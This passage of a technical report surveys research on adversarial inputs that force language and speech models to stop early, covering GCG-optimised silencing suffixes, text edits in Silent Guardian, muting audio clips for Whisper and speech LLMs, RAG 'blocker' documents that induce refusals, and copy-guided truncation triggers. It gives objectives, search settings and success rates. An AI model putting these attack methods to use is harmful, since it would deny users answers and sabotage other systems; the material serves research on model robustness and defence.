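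The mean can also misrepresent the responses users receive. If half of all responses stop at once and the other half run to 200 tokens, the mean is about 100 tokens, a length that no response has. A constant stopping probability of 0.01 gives the same mean, but only 1% of responses are empty. The median doesn't help in the first case, because any value between the two lengths qualifies. Plotting P(τ > t) against t distinguishes the two cases. In the first, the curve drops to one half immediately and stays there until step 200, while in the second it declines gradually.

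The same ambiguity affects published averages. Miao and colleagues report a mean response length of 13,346 tokens for one attacked model, with a limit of 16,384. That average could arise if every response ended at around 13,000 tokens, or if 81% of responses hit the limit and the rest were almost empty.

### Separating the end token's advantage from entropy

A model can become less likely to stop because the end token has lost ground to the likeliest words, or because more words have become plausible. An identity in the appendix of *Chatter Attack* puts these into separate terms. It uses entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads its probability:

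H_t = −Σ f_i · log f_i

Here f_i is the probability of token i at step t. Entropy is zero if one token has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, log V, if all V tokens are equally likely.

The derivation starts from softmax. Write Z for the sum of exp(z_i) over the vocabulary, so that log f_i = z_i − log Z. For the end token this gives

log h_t = z_end − log Z.

Substituting the same expression into the definition of entropy gives

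H_t = log Z − Σ f_i · z_i.

The last sum is the mean logit, weighted by each token's probability. Adding the two equations cancels log Z, and moving H_t to the other side gives

log h_t = (z_end − Σ f_i · z_i) − H_t.

Miao and colleagues call the term in brackets the centred advantage of the end token and write it Δ_t. It compares the end token's logit with the logits of the tokens the model is likely to produce. Δ_t stays the same when a constant is added to every logit, so it can be compared across prompts and models, unlike a raw logit.

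In the three-token example, the mean logit is 4.73 and the end token's logit is 0, so Δ is −4.73. Subtracting the entropy, 0.40, gives log h = −5.13, so h is 0.59%, as found earlier. After the end token's logit rises to 8, Δ is 0.17 and the entropy is 0.23, so log h is −0.05 and h is 94.6%. Nearly all of the change in log h comes from Δ.

At a fixed Δ, higher entropy means a lower stopping probability. When Δ is −5, the stopping probability is 0.45% at an entropy of 0.4 and 0.03% at an entropy of 3. Partly for this reason, *Chatter Attack* tries to prolong responses by searching for prompts that increase entropy.

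The two terms don't move independently, however. In the example, the end token's logit rose by 8 but Δ rose by only 4.9, because the end token had become a large part of the mean. Raising the entropy can likewise raise Δ by enough to cancel the benefit. A completely flat distribution over 32,000 tokens would make stopping more likely, because it gives each token a probability of 3.1 × 10⁻⁵, which is more than Alpaca typically gives its end token at the first step.

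Miao and colleagues deal with this by assuming that Δ falls in proportion to later tokens' attention to the opening phrase. The identity is exact for any softmax distribution, but this link to attention is an approximation. The identity can therefore show which term changed, but not why the input changed it.

### What hosted services return

With white-box access, an experimenter can compute all of these measures. Hosted services return much less information. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* describes an option that returns the log-probability of each token in the reply. A developer can also request up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, though the service sometimes returns fewer. If the token in the reply was not among the top 20, the service reports −9999.0, a placeholder that would distort any average that included it.

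Few of OpenAI's newer models offer this option. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, GPT-5.4 returns log-probabilities only when the developer sets its reasoning effort to "none". Requesting them at any other setting, or from the original GPT-5, produces an error. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* lists "none" among that model's reasoning-effort settings but doesn't mention log-probabilities.

The most recent models may not offer log-probabilities. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol don't accept the "none" setting. If log-probabilities still require that setting, as they do for GPT-5.4, these models don't return them. The vendor EvoLink lists log-probabilities as rejected for GPT-6 Astra, which supports this reading but isn't confirmation from OpenAI. GPT-4o, which *Do Stop Me Now* used for its first-token measurements, is due to shut down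 on 14 January 2027.

Access to Gemini's log-probabilities has depended on the interface. *Do Stop Me Now* obtained the top 20 tokens from Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2025. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Jiri_Podivin asked about an error and was told that Gemini did not yet support log-probabilities through its OpenAI-compatible interface. The thread is undated and doesn't show what Google's own interface returns for current models.

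Even where the option works, it may leave out the end token. According to OpenAI's reference page, the option returns log-probabilities for tokens in the message's content. An empty response has no such tokens, so it may come with no log-probabilities, and this is the case that matters most for silencing. It is also unclear from the page whether an end token can appear among the 20 alternatives to an ordinary word. A user in the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* claims that OpenAI hides information about special tokens, but offers no evidence.

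If the service includes end tokens in its list of most probable tokens, an end token missing from the list can be no more probable than the last token listed. If the service filters end tokens out, their absence doesn't indicate how probable they were. An experimenter could check which is the case by requesting answers of one or two sentences and looking at the alternatives listed at the start of the second sentence, where stopping should be a likely option.

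A list of 20 tokens is also too short to compute an exact KL divergence. Pooling the tokens that don't appear in both lists into a single category gives a lower bound on the divergence, because merging categories cannot increase it.

Without log-probabilities, an experimenter has to count outcomes. If 1,000 samples contain no empty response, the probability of an empty response is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. This bound is too coarse to detect a rise from 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ to 0.001. The interface also returns the reason generation ended, but OpenAI uses the same label, "stop", for a natural end and for a stop string set by the developer. For reasoning models, it returns the number of hidden reasoning tokens, which experimenters can use to measure length but not the probability of stopping at each step.

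Another setting could make rare end tokens measurable. OpenAI lets developers add a number between −100 and 100 to a chosen token's logit before sampling. Adding b to the end token's logit raises its log-odds by exactly b. If half of the responses are empty with b = 10.9, the original log-odds were −10.9. A thousand samples are then enough to estimate a probability that would otherwise require more than a million. The reference page doesn't specify whether this setting accepts end tokens, and it says newer reasoning models may not support every parameter.

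## How can an optimised input make a model say nothing?

Someone with access to a model's weights can search for input tokens that make the end token likely at the first step of the response. Two groups of researchers did this with text on models from 2023, and others later did it with sound. The most effective inputs almost always made the model return an empty response. Inputs worked much more reliably when the search had allowed for the text that would surround them.

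### The objective

The search needs a quantity to minimise. For silencing, this is the negative logarithm of the end token's probability at the first response position:

loss = −log p(end | prompt)

The loss is zero when the end token has a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The loss is 10.9 at Alpaca's typical probability of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, 0.69 at a probability of 0.5, and 0.05 at 0.95.

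Zhao and colleagues arrive at this loss by starting from the expected length of the response. Counting the end token, the empty response has a length of 1. If p is its probability and L is the average length of all other responses, then

expected length = p × 1 + (1 − p) × L.

No response can be shorter than 1 token, and the expected length reaches 1 exactly when p = 1, so making the end token certain minimises both the loss and the expected length. If p is just below 1, the software's length limit still bounds the expected length. With a limit of B tokens, the expected length is at most 1 + (1 − p)(B − 1), which is about 6 tokens when B = 500 and p = 0.99.

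When an empty response is not close to certain, making one more likely can conflict with reducing the expected length. Suppose one edit to a prompt makes half the responses empty and leaves the others at 100 tokens, for an expected length of 50.5. Another edit makes 60% of responses empty, but the rest run to 300 tokens, for an expected length of 120.6. The search would choose the second edit, because the loss depends only on the probabilities for the first token. However, computing the loss takes only one run of the model per prompt, whereas estimating the expected length would mean generating many complete responses.

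The silencing loss also has an advantage over many other objectives because a search can't minimise it in an unintended way. At the minimum, the end token has a probability of 1 at the first step, so the response must be empty. Geiping and colleagues describe a different objective that penalised a list of typical refusal phrases. The search found inputs that made LLaMA-2 refuse in Shakespearean English, which made the listed phrases unlikely even though the model was still refusing.

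### How greedy coordinate gradient finds the tokens

Tokens are discrete, so a search cannot adjust them by small amounts as it could adjust the brightness of a pixel. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Andy Zou and three co-authors published in 2023 as a method for jailbreaks, uses gradients to suggest replacements and then tests them. It starts from some initial tokens and repeats four steps:

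1. **Gradient.** The software represents each input token as a one-hot vector, a list with one number for every entry in the vocabulary, where the token's own entry is 1 and the rest are 0. It computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each of these numbers.
2. **Candidates.** For each position, it lists the tokens whose gradients predict the largest fall in the loss.
3. **Evaluation.** It creates a batch of variants, each with one randomly chosen replacement from these lists, and runs the model on every variant to obtain its actual loss.
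4. **Selection.** It keeps the variant with the lowest loss as the starting point for the next round.

If g is the gradient at a position, replacing token a with token b changes the loss by roughly g_b − g_a. This estimate is exact only for tiny changes, and a token swap is a large change. The third step is necessary because a replacement that looks promising in the second step may raise the loss when the model is run on it.

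Geiping and colleagues listed up to 256 candidate tokens per position, tested 512 variants per round and ran 500 to 3,000 rounds. A 500-round search for a 16-token input tests 256,000 variants. LLaMA-2's vocabulary has 25,420 tokens made up of ASCII characters (basic Latin letters, digits and common symbols), which can form more than 10⁷⁰ sequences of that length. The search tests a minute fraction of them and is not guaranteed to find the best one.

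The optimised input may also be impossible to type. GCG works on token numbers, but chat users send text, which a tokenizer then splits again. If the search places "study" before "ing" and the vocabulary has a token for "studying", the tokenizer may return that single token, so the model receives a different input. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which presents a toolbox for attacking language models, notes that such merges also occur where the adversarial suffix meets the user's prompt or the chat template. Correcting these and other formatting errors, including mistakes with end-of-turn tokens, raised measured attack success by up to 28% on some models, with the same weights, data and attack algorithms. That figure is for attacks in general, but the same problem affects silencing inputs. Geiping and colleagues used ASCII tokens by default partly because this makes invalid sequences less common.

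### Sixteen tokens that end the turn after any instruction

An input optimised for one prompt may fail on the next. Geiping and colleagues wanted inputs that silence LLaMA-2-7b-chat whatever instruction comes before them, a property that researchers call universality. They drew random instructions from the Alpaca training set, placed the adversarial tokens after each instruction and closed the user's turn with the usual formatting. The loss was the average over these contexts:

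loss = average over contexts c of −log p(end | c, adversarial tokens)

Each round of the random-context experiments tested all variants on the same 8 to 32 contexts, so that no variant would win because it was tested on easier instructions.

The logarithm matters more here than for a single prompt. Suppose an input gives the end token a probability of 90% after one instruction and 0.1% after another. If the end token's logit rises slightly after both, the loss falls ten times as fast for the second instruction, so the search concentrates on the instruction where the input still fails. If the researchers had averaged plain probabilities instead, the second instruction would contribute almost nothing, because a small rise in the logit barely changes a probability near zero.

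The search found 16-token inputs that force an immediate end token. Geiping and colleagues print two, one made of ASCII tokens and one that contains no letters. They also list ten more examples, some much longer than 16 tokens. Nine of these succeeded 100% of the time and one 73% of the time. To calculate success rates, the researchers sampled 50 responses per input and measured how much of the target each response reproduced. Because the target here is a single end token, the rate is in effect the share of responses that ended immediately.

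The search succeeded even with few tokens to choose from. Two of the 100% examples came from a set of 1,582 non-alphabetic tokens, and another came from a set of 94 single characters. The 73% example came from the same 94 characters, so very small sets may make the search harder, but two examples are too few to tell.

If all 50 sampled responses are empty, the true rate of empty responses is above 94% with 95% confidence. This is strong evidence that such inputs exist for this model, but weaker evidence of how easily a search finds them, because Geiping and colleagues do not report how many searches failed. They also don't report how often 16 random tokens would produce an empty response, or how many instructions they used for testing. A random string after an instruction might confuse the model, but it is unlikely to produce an empty response nearly every time, given the low probabilities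 of empty responses measured for related models.

The contexts were also fairly uniform. Alpaca consists of single instructions, and every conversation began with the same system prompt, an early default from Meta with instructions to be helpful and safe. The results therefore don't show whether the inputs would still work under a different system prompt, in the middle of a long conversation or after a document of several thousand words.

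Geiping and colleagues also tried another way to exploit control tokens that users cannot send directly. Their "collision attack" searches for adversarial tokens that have the same effect as a forbidden word, by minimising the KL divergence between the model's predictions after the word and its predictions after the tokens. It worked for a person's name on the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 chat model. In principle, the same method could imitate an end token in the input, but such attacks were no more successful than optimising for the desired behaviour directly.

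The researchers suggest that forced end tokens could interrupt an agent, a model that carries out tasks through other software, or even shut down one that had escaped human control, but they tested only a chatbot. An end token ends only one response, so whether the agent stops depends on the program running it. If that program sends a new request after every empty response, the agent would keep running unless the adversarial tokens were still in its context.

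### Editing a text so that models fall silent on it

*Silent Guardian*, by Zhao and colleagues, uses the same loss to protect texts. To stop others from using a language model to plagiarise an article or infer private details from a post, an author edits the text before publishing it. A model given the edited version should then return nothing. The adversarial tokens replace tokens scattered through the text instead of forming a suffix, and a human reader should still be able to follow it.

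This requires restricting the candidates. For each token in the text, the method finds the 10 tokens with the most similar embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model) and keeps the five it ranks highest by gradient. It then tests 1,024 variants with one replacement each, keeps the best and repeats this for 15 rounds. A text of 40 tokens has only about 200 permitted replacements per round, so the 1,024 variants cover nearly all of them. At most 15 tokens change in total, and often fewer, because several rounds tend to revise the same position.

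Zhao and colleagues tested the method on LLaMA-7B, Guanaco and Vicuna, another chat model of the same size derived from LLaMA. The texts were 80 prompts in nine categories from the Vicuna project's website. For comparison, they minimised the same loss with two older methods, PEZ and GBDA. The table gives the average probability of the end token after editing. The last two columns are for Vicuna, on which PEZ did better than GBDA.

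| Prompt category | Vicuna | LLaMA | Guanaco | Vicuna with PEZ | Characters changed, relative to text length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 27% |
| Role play | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 26% |
| Common sense | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.07 | 21% |
| Estimation | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 21% |
| Counterfactual | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 36% |
| Coding | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 37% |
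| Mathematics | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 46% |
| Generic | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 37% |
| Knowledge | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 24% |

On all three models, the two older methods stayed at 0.10 or below. PEZ altered Vicuna's prompts about as heavily as the newer method did, changing between 20% and 49% of the characters, and preserved their meaning about as well. Silencing the model therefore depends on which replacements are chosen, not only on how much the text is damaged. Zhao and colleagues did not run ordinary GCG for comparison, so it remains unknown how much restricting the search to similar tokens weakens the attack.

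Each "success rate" in the table is an average of end-token probabilities, not the share of responses that were empty. With greedy decoding, that share could be very different. For example, if every prompt in a category had an end-token probability of 0.60, the average would be 0.60 but all the responses would be empty.

#### Where the end token started

Zhao and colleagues looked at Vicuna's distribution on six of the prompts before any editing. A newline ranked first, and the end token usually ranked second or third. The end token's high rank is surprising for a chat model that has just received a request, and Zhao and colleagues also call it unexpected.

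The input format may explain it. Their paper does not describe placing the texts in a chat template, and a newline is a natural continuation of bare text. If the model saw the prompts without a template, the end token would only mark the end of a piece of text, which is a more ordinary prediction than ending a turn without answering. The edits would then have needed to raise the token's probability by less than the 1-in-400,000 figure for Guanaco suggests, since Yoshida and colleagues measured that figure in the model's own format. Repeating the experiment inside the correct template would show how much of the effect depends on the format.

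The end token seems easier to promote than its high starting rank alone would explain. On the same six prompts, Zhao and colleagues also optimised for the tokens ranked just above and just below it. After ten rounds, the end token and the newline were likely, but most of the other tokens had responded much less. Some that started out more likely than the end token ended up less likely. The test covers only one model and very few prompts.

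#### Readability and length

The edits are more noticeable than the method aims for. Many only change a letter's case or substitute a similar-looking character, but others introduce misspellings or replace words, such as "email" with "contact". In short prompts, a fifth to nearly half of the characters changed. When the researchers chose candidate replacements with BERT, a language model that suggests words to fit a sentence, the text became more fluent but its meaning changed. In one example, a request for a review of a science fiction film became a request about an action comedy.

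In longer texts, the edits change a smaller share of the characters without making the end token less likely. In passages from a novel, they changed about 18% of the characters at 40 tokens but only 6% or 7% at 120 tokens, because the number of rounds stayed the same. The end token's probability stayed between 0.81 and 0.83 on Vicuna and rose from 0.49 to 0.69 on LLaMA. A longer text has more positions to edit, so the search is more likely to find a few replacements with a large effect.

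#### What happens when users add instructions

People who want a model to process an article usually include an instruction, such as a request for a summary or a rewrite. Zhao and colleagues therefore tested the edited passages with six short instructions, three placed before the text and three after it, without repeating the optimisation. The table gives the end token's probability without an instruction and its range across the six instructions.

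| Model | 40 tokens, text alone | 40 tokens, with an instruction | 120 tokens, text alone | 120 tokens, with an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 0.84 | 0.25 to 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.37 to 0.56 |
| LLaMA | 0.49 | 0.11 to 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.12 to 0.37 |
| Guanaco | 0.57 | 0.12 to 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.22 to 0.52 |

The values with an instruction are the relevant ones for the method's purpose, and they are much lower. If the probability of an empty response is 0.25, a plagiarist who samples a response gets an answer three times out of four and can try again after an empty one. Zhao and colleagues describe the remaining probabilities as relatively high and conclude that instructions reduce the probability less for longer texts. The results for LLaMA and Guanaco mostly support that conclusion about length, but on Vicuna, instructions placed before the text lowered the probability to between 0.43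 and 0.48 at 40 tokens and to almost the same range at 120.

The protection also weakens when the text itself changes. In 120-token passages edited for Vicuna, randomly deleting 5% of the words lowered the end token's probability from 0.80 to 0.48, and deleting 20% lowered it to 0.15. The replacements evidently work together with the words around them.

Including instructions in the optimisation largely solves the first problem. In a further experiment on Vicuna, Zhao and colleagues averaged the loss over five requests to rewrite the text, as Geiping and colleagues did with instructions. The end token's probability reached 0.88 to 0.91 with those five requests, and still averaged 0.81 with 100 other rewriting requests that ChatGPT had generated. The edits therefore work for a whole kind of request, although every request came before the text and asked for a rewrite. The results were weaker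 when Zhao and colleagues tried texts edited for one model on the other two.

### Silencing models that listen

Speech offers a cleaner test because sound is continuous, so a search can adjust a recording in tiny steps along the gradient and needs no list of candidate tokens. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) optimised short audio clips to make Whisper, OpenAI's family of speech recognition models, transcribe nothing. Whisper is not a chat model, but it also writes one token at a time and stops at an end token, so the objective is still to make the end token come first.

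The researchers optimised one clip for each of eight Whisper models, which have between 39 million and 769 million parameters. Each clip lasts 0.64 seconds and goes before the speech. They kept the clips quieter than typical speech, and the clips' frequency patterns suggest that they would sound like static. They optimised the clips on 2,864 recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobooks, and tested them on 2,939 others. Without a clip, no transcript was empty and the average transcript had about 18 words. With the clip, between 97.8% and 99.7% of transcripts were empty, depending on the model.

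Raina and colleagues also placed a random clip before the recordings and found no difference from using no clip. This rules out the possibility that any unexpected noise at the start would silence the model.

The clip failed mostly on long recordings. For the smallest multilingual model, the recordings it still transcribed averaged 74.6 words, compared with 17.8 for those where the clip worked. Even when it failed, the clip shortened the transcripts to 11 words on average, almost entirely because the model omitted words rather than substituting others.

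The clips still worked on more than 92% of recordings from three other English collections, which included lectures and television programmes. They were much less reliable when the researchers had Whisper translate speech from other languages into English, although the clip for the smallest model still silenced at least 94% of recordings. For the largest model tested, the rate was 51% for German, 22% for Russian, 16% for Korean and 11% for French. In the translation tests, both the recordings and the control tokens that specify Whisper's task and the spoken language differed from those used in the optimisation.

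#### Speech language models

Some newer systems connect a speech encoder, which turns sound into numbers, to a full chat-tuned language model, so the user can supply a recording with a written request. In *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested two of them, Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio and IBM's Granite-Speech, whose language models have seven and eight billion parameters respectively. They asked each model to transcribe LibriSpeech recordings, and the table shows the share for which it returned nothing.

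| Length of clip | Qwen2-Audio, greedy decoding | Qwen2-Audio, beam search | Granite-Speech, greedy decoding | Granite-Speech, beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 seconds | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 1.6 seconds | 95.5% | 95.8% | 74.0% | 17.3% |
| 3.2 seconds | 100% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 46.0% |
| 6.4 seconds | 100% | 100% | 100% | 81.1% |

A clip as short as the one for Whisper had almost no effect, and Ma and colleagues attribute this to the models' larger size. The two systems also differ from Whisper in design and training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. Ma and colleagues also count responses containing only spaces or line breaks as silent, so the end token was not always the first token.

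The results for Granite-Speech show how much the decoding method can matter. The default beam search setting in this experiment favoured longer responses, so an empty response could lose to a longer one even when the end token ranked first. With the 3.2-second clip and beam search, 46% of responses were empty, yet the average length fell only from 17.8 words to 16.2, an example of the conflict between the loss and the expected length. The non-empty responses must therefore have averaged about 30 words, and the researchers report that the model sometimes repeated phrases.

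The clip for Qwen2-Audio also worked with requests other than transcription. When Ma and colleagues asked for a French translation, it silenced at least 97% of recordings in all four English collections. When they asked for the speaker's gender, the rate was about 97% in three collections and 85% in the fourth. The language of the recording made more difference. With the transcription request, the clip silenced 98% of Chinese recordings but only 74% of German ones.

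An optimised clip can also silence a model selectively, based on the speaker's gender or language. Ma and colleagues optimised a clip for Qwen2-Audio with two targets, an end token for recordings of women and the normal transcript for recordings of men. It silenced the model on 92% of the women's recordings and 15% of the men's. A clip with the targets swapped silenced it on 71% of the men's recordings and left the length of women's transcripts almost unchanged. Another clip silenced it on 93% of Chinese recordings and no English ones. The model's first-token distribution can therefore depend on the combination of an adversarial input and an ordinary property of the speech, such as its language.

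These results come from chat-tuned models newer than those in the text experiments, but they don't show that typed text could silence the same models as easily. The search can adjust each of the 51,200 sound samples in a 3.2-second clip almost freely, while sixteen ASCII tokens give it only 16 choices, each from a fixed list.

### Silence and refusal

A user may also fail to get an answer because the model refuses. A refusal is a normal response in words, such as an apology and a statement that the model can't help, followed by an end token. Inducing one requires a different objective. If the opening words of the refusal are the tokens t_1 to t_m, the loss is

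loss = −log p(t_1 | prompt) − log p(t_2 | prompt, t_1) − … − log p(t_m | prompt, t_1, …, t_(m−1)).

Minimising this loss makes an empty response less likely, because raising the probability of the refusal's first word leaves less for the end token at the same step. An input that makes a model refuse every time may leave the end token's probability at that step close to zero. Measuring only that probability will therefore miss the refusals, and counting only the requests without a useful answer will not separate refusals from empty responses.

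Zhao and colleagues mention an induced refusal as another way to protect a text but did not test it. Geiping and colleagues produced inputs that maximise the chance of a refusal from LLaMA-2-7b-chat after randomly chosen contexts. Many of these inputs contain words for weapons or other dangerous subjects, so the search exploited the model's safety training. The system prompt probably helped as well, since Meta had withdrawn it for causing too many refusals of harmless requests, according to Geiping and colleagues. They give examples of the refusals but no success rates, so one can't tell whether a refusal is easier to induce than silence.

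Refusals can also come from a document that the user never sees. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a database for passages related to a question and gives them to the model along with the question. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) describes "blocker" documents, which an attacker adds to such a database. When the software retrieves one for the targeted question, the model declines to answer. One method for creating them needs no access to weights or gradients, because it improves the text using the system's answers to repeated queries.

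Users may find this kind of refusal harder to recognise as an attack than an empty reply, because a polite statement that the system cannot answer looks like normal behaviour. An empty reply looks like a malfunction, and software can detect it by checking the length. However, the blocker documents themselves were easy to detect in the experiments, and each one targeted a particular question. *Machine Against the RAG* leaves open whether a single document could block a whole class of questions, as Geiping and colleagues' inputs made LLaMA-2 give empty replies after many different instructions.

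## Can an input cut a response or its reasoning short partway?

An end token can also arrive partway through a response. Researchers have had much less success causing this than silencing a model entirely. One group found strings that made a model stop when the researchers wrote them into its reasoning, but the same method failed when the string had to be in the prompt. The clearest related effect produced by a prompt is a fault in DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model, which sometimes worked through a whole problem and then returned no answer.

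### Why truncation is harder to optimise

In a search for silencing inputs, every token before the target position belongs to the prompt, so the search knows the whole context. To end a response at step k, it has to minimise a different loss:

loss = −log p(end | prompt, r_1, …, r_(k−1))

The tokens r_1 to r_(k−1) don't exist until the model generates them, and they depend on the prompt. Each time the search replaces an adversarial token, the model may begin its response differently, and the end token then has to follow words that the search didn't include.

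Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) cannot easily account for this. Its gradient estimates how a new input token would change the loss on a fixed text, but not how that token would change the words the model generates. Testing candidates would also be slower, because the software would have to generate the start of a response for each one.

An attacker can use less compute by choosing a likely opening, holding it fixed and raising the end token's probability after it. This works only if the model writes that opening. Suppose the opening has 20 tokens and the model gives each of them a probability of 0.9 when the adversarial tokens are in the prompt. The model then writes the whole opening in only about 12% of responses, so at most that share can break off as planned.

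Cutting a response short is easier if it doesn't matter where the response ends. If an input raised the probability of stopping to 5% at every step, half of all responses would end within 14 tokens. The input would still need to have this effect after many different response openings.

### Triggers that the model copies

The problem would be smaller if the model copied the adversarial tokens next to the target position. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to achieve this with a "copy-guided attack" in *When LLMs Copy to Think*. Reasoning models often repeat names from the prompt, such as the names of functions in code. In their scenario, a developer asks a model to analyse code from a public repository, where an attacker has chosen one of the function names. When the model repeats that name in its reasoning, the attacker's tokens come directly before the next prediction.

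Copying can carry an effect from the prompt into the reasoning, though in this example it makes the output too long instead of cutting it short. Li and colleagues gave a function a name made of one word repeated many times. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a smaller model trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1, began to copy the name and repeated the word until it reached the token limit. It did so whether the request was to find security flaws, summarise the code or repair it.

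For the optimised triggers, they used an even smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and a 35-line program with no security flaws. They replaced one function name with the trigger and chose five targets for the tokens that follow it in the reasoning. Two of the targets were control tokens: the end token, and the end-of-thinking token, which closes the reasoning and lets the answer begin. The others were a repeated word, the opening of a refusal and a false statement that the function is vulnerable. The loss for one case is

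loss = −log p(target | instruction, code containing the trigger, reasoning so far, trigger).

The trigger appears in the code and again as a copy in the reasoning. A general attack would have to work for every instruction a developer might give and all reasoning that might precede the copy. Li and colleagues couldn't list all of these, so they defined four easier versions.

| What the search had to handle | End token and end-of-thinking token | The three other targets | Time on one GPU |
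|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger optimised only in the reasoning, with the prompt held fixed | succeeded | succeeded | not reported |
| Same trigger in prompt and reasoning, with one instruction and one piece of reasoning | failed | succeeded | about 6 hours per case |
| The same, with 25 pieces of reasoning | not completed | not completed | 80 days (estimate) |
| The same, with 25 instructions and 25 pieces of reasoning | not completed | not completed | over 8,000 days (estimate) |

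In the easiest version, the researchers in effect wrote the optimised string into the model's reasoning themselves. An attacker who controls only the code cannot do this, and the model could not have copied the string from the prompt, which contained a different one. This makes the task much like silencing, but with a long fixed context made up of the instruction, the code and some reasoning. The success shows that this model can end its response or its thinking mid-sentence after certain strings. Li and colleagues give one example for each target, without probabilities or a count of failed searches.

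Once the same trigger had to appear in both places, the attack couldn't make either control token follow it. These results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that the attack "reliably induces" premature termination.

Li and colleagues do not explain why the control tokens failed where the other targets succeeded. Part of the reason may be that more code follows the trigger in the prompt, so a model that tends to copy will favour that code over an end token when the trigger appears again. This can't be the whole explanation, because the refusal faced the same obstacle and still succeeded. Control tokens may also start from a lower probability in the middle of a sentence, where the model has learned to continue.

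The search takes hours because changing the trigger in the prompt affects the model's internal calculations for every later token, including all the reasoning up to the copy. The computation also grows with the square of the number of cases optimised at once. The longest estimate is 8,000 days, or about 22 years, on one GPU for a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. These figures are for one search method, and a more efficient one might be practical.

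### Early endings after an inserted phrase

A model may also stop early when researchers insert text into its output for another purpose. In *From Threat to Tool*, a paper mainly about jailbreaks, Chae, Jin and Kim (2025) inserted phrases into Llama 3.1 8B's responses during generation. The end token was often the most probable next token between steps 10 and 30, even though responses could run to 300 tokens.

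The measurement doesn't show how much of the early stopping the inserted phrases caused. Chae and colleagues plot the end token's probabilities, but they don't report what share of responses ended early or plot the same probabilities for responses without an inserted phrase. Llama also normally refuses the requests they used, often in a single short sentence, so some of the early endings may be refusals of the usual length.

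The end token can rank high during reasoning even without an attack. *Well, Keep Thinking* (2025) presents a method that inserts a word such as "Well" whenever the end token is among the most probable next tokens. In its experiments, models differed in how early and how strongly the end token became a candidate. The same adversarial input could therefore cut short one model's response but not another's, simply because the first model was already closer to stopping.

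### What a model loses when its reasoning ends early

An early end-of-thinking token does less obvious damage than an early end token, because the model still answers. Li and colleagues do not settle how much worse the answer becomes. Research on reducing the computation used for reasoning suggests that answer quality often drops only slightly if the model has already done much of its thinking.

*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) looked for the earliest step at which a model's provisional answer matched its final one. Across five models, between 41% and 52% of the reasoning tokens came after that step. This measure can overstate how much of the reasoning was unnecessary, because a model may reach its final answer, abandon it and return to it later.

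*Concise-9B* (2026) uses a stricter test. It forces an answer after every 2,048 tokens of thinking and counts the answer as fixed only when all later checks agree with it. In 88% of cases on one set of problems and 83% on another, the answer was fixed before the thinking ended. In half of all cases, it was fixed within the first 36% of the thinking.

Some models do worse when they continue thinking. *ThinkBrake* (2025) describes a method that uses a difference in log-probability between tokens to decide when to end the thinking. It compares this method with an oracle, which chooses the stopping point with hindsight, on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. In 16 cases the method got the answer wrong and the oracle got it right, but the method had stopped earlier than the oracle in only two of them. In one example, the model had solved the problem and then abandoned the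 solution as it kept thinking.

A truncation attack can still do harm despite these findings. An attacker would not wait for the answer to settle, and in half of the cases in *Concise-9B* it settled only after more than a third of the thinking. A settled answer can also be wrong, since both measures compare it with the model's own final answer, not the correct one. The figures mean that accuracy alone is a poor test of whether an input shortened the reasoning, so an experimenter also has to record where the end-of-thinking token appeared.

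### Reasoning without an answer in DeepSeek-R1

#### An accidental finding

In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning models notice errors in reasoning they receive as input. They took the reasoning that one such model, DeepSeek-R1, had produced on a mathematical problem, changed a digit in a result and sent the altered reasoning back with the question. For some word problems, DeepSeek-R1 then produced what looked like a fairly complete solution in its reasoning but left the final answer field empty.

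The fault, which the researchers call "thinking stopped", also occurred when they sent DeepSeek-R1 its own reasoning as a new prompt without changing any digits. They describe its probability as extremely high but give no rate. Their comparison of reasoning times covers only three of the six word problems because the other three showed the fault. They also tested models from other companies, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, but report the fault only for DeepSeek-R1.

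They also reported that the fault seldom occurred with plain arithmetic. A month later, a follow-up paper, *Token-Efficient Prompt Injection Attack* (Cui, Cai and Wang, 2025), found the opposite. The researchers generated random arithmetic problems, had DeepSeek-R1 solve them and sent its reasoning back to it, until they had 25 prompts per operation that produced an empty answer, across four operations.

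| Operation | Attempts needed for 25 empty answers | Share of attempts that gave an empty answer | Average length of the 25 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 33 | 76% | 2,810 tokens |
| Subtraction | 37 | 68% | 2,625 tokens |
| Multiplication | 25 | 100% | 5,648 tokens |
| Division | 30 | 83% | 6,938 tokens |

Overall, 100 of 125 attempts (80%) gave an empty answer. At that rate, the fault can't be a rare accident of sampling.

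The researchers then had another language model shorten the prompts to about 60% of their length and tried each one three times. The shortened subtraction prompts produced an empty answer in 65.33% of tries and the shortened multiplication prompts in 33.33%. Shortening made the subtraction prompts more effective and the multiplication and division prompts less effective, which suggests that length alone does not determine the effect.

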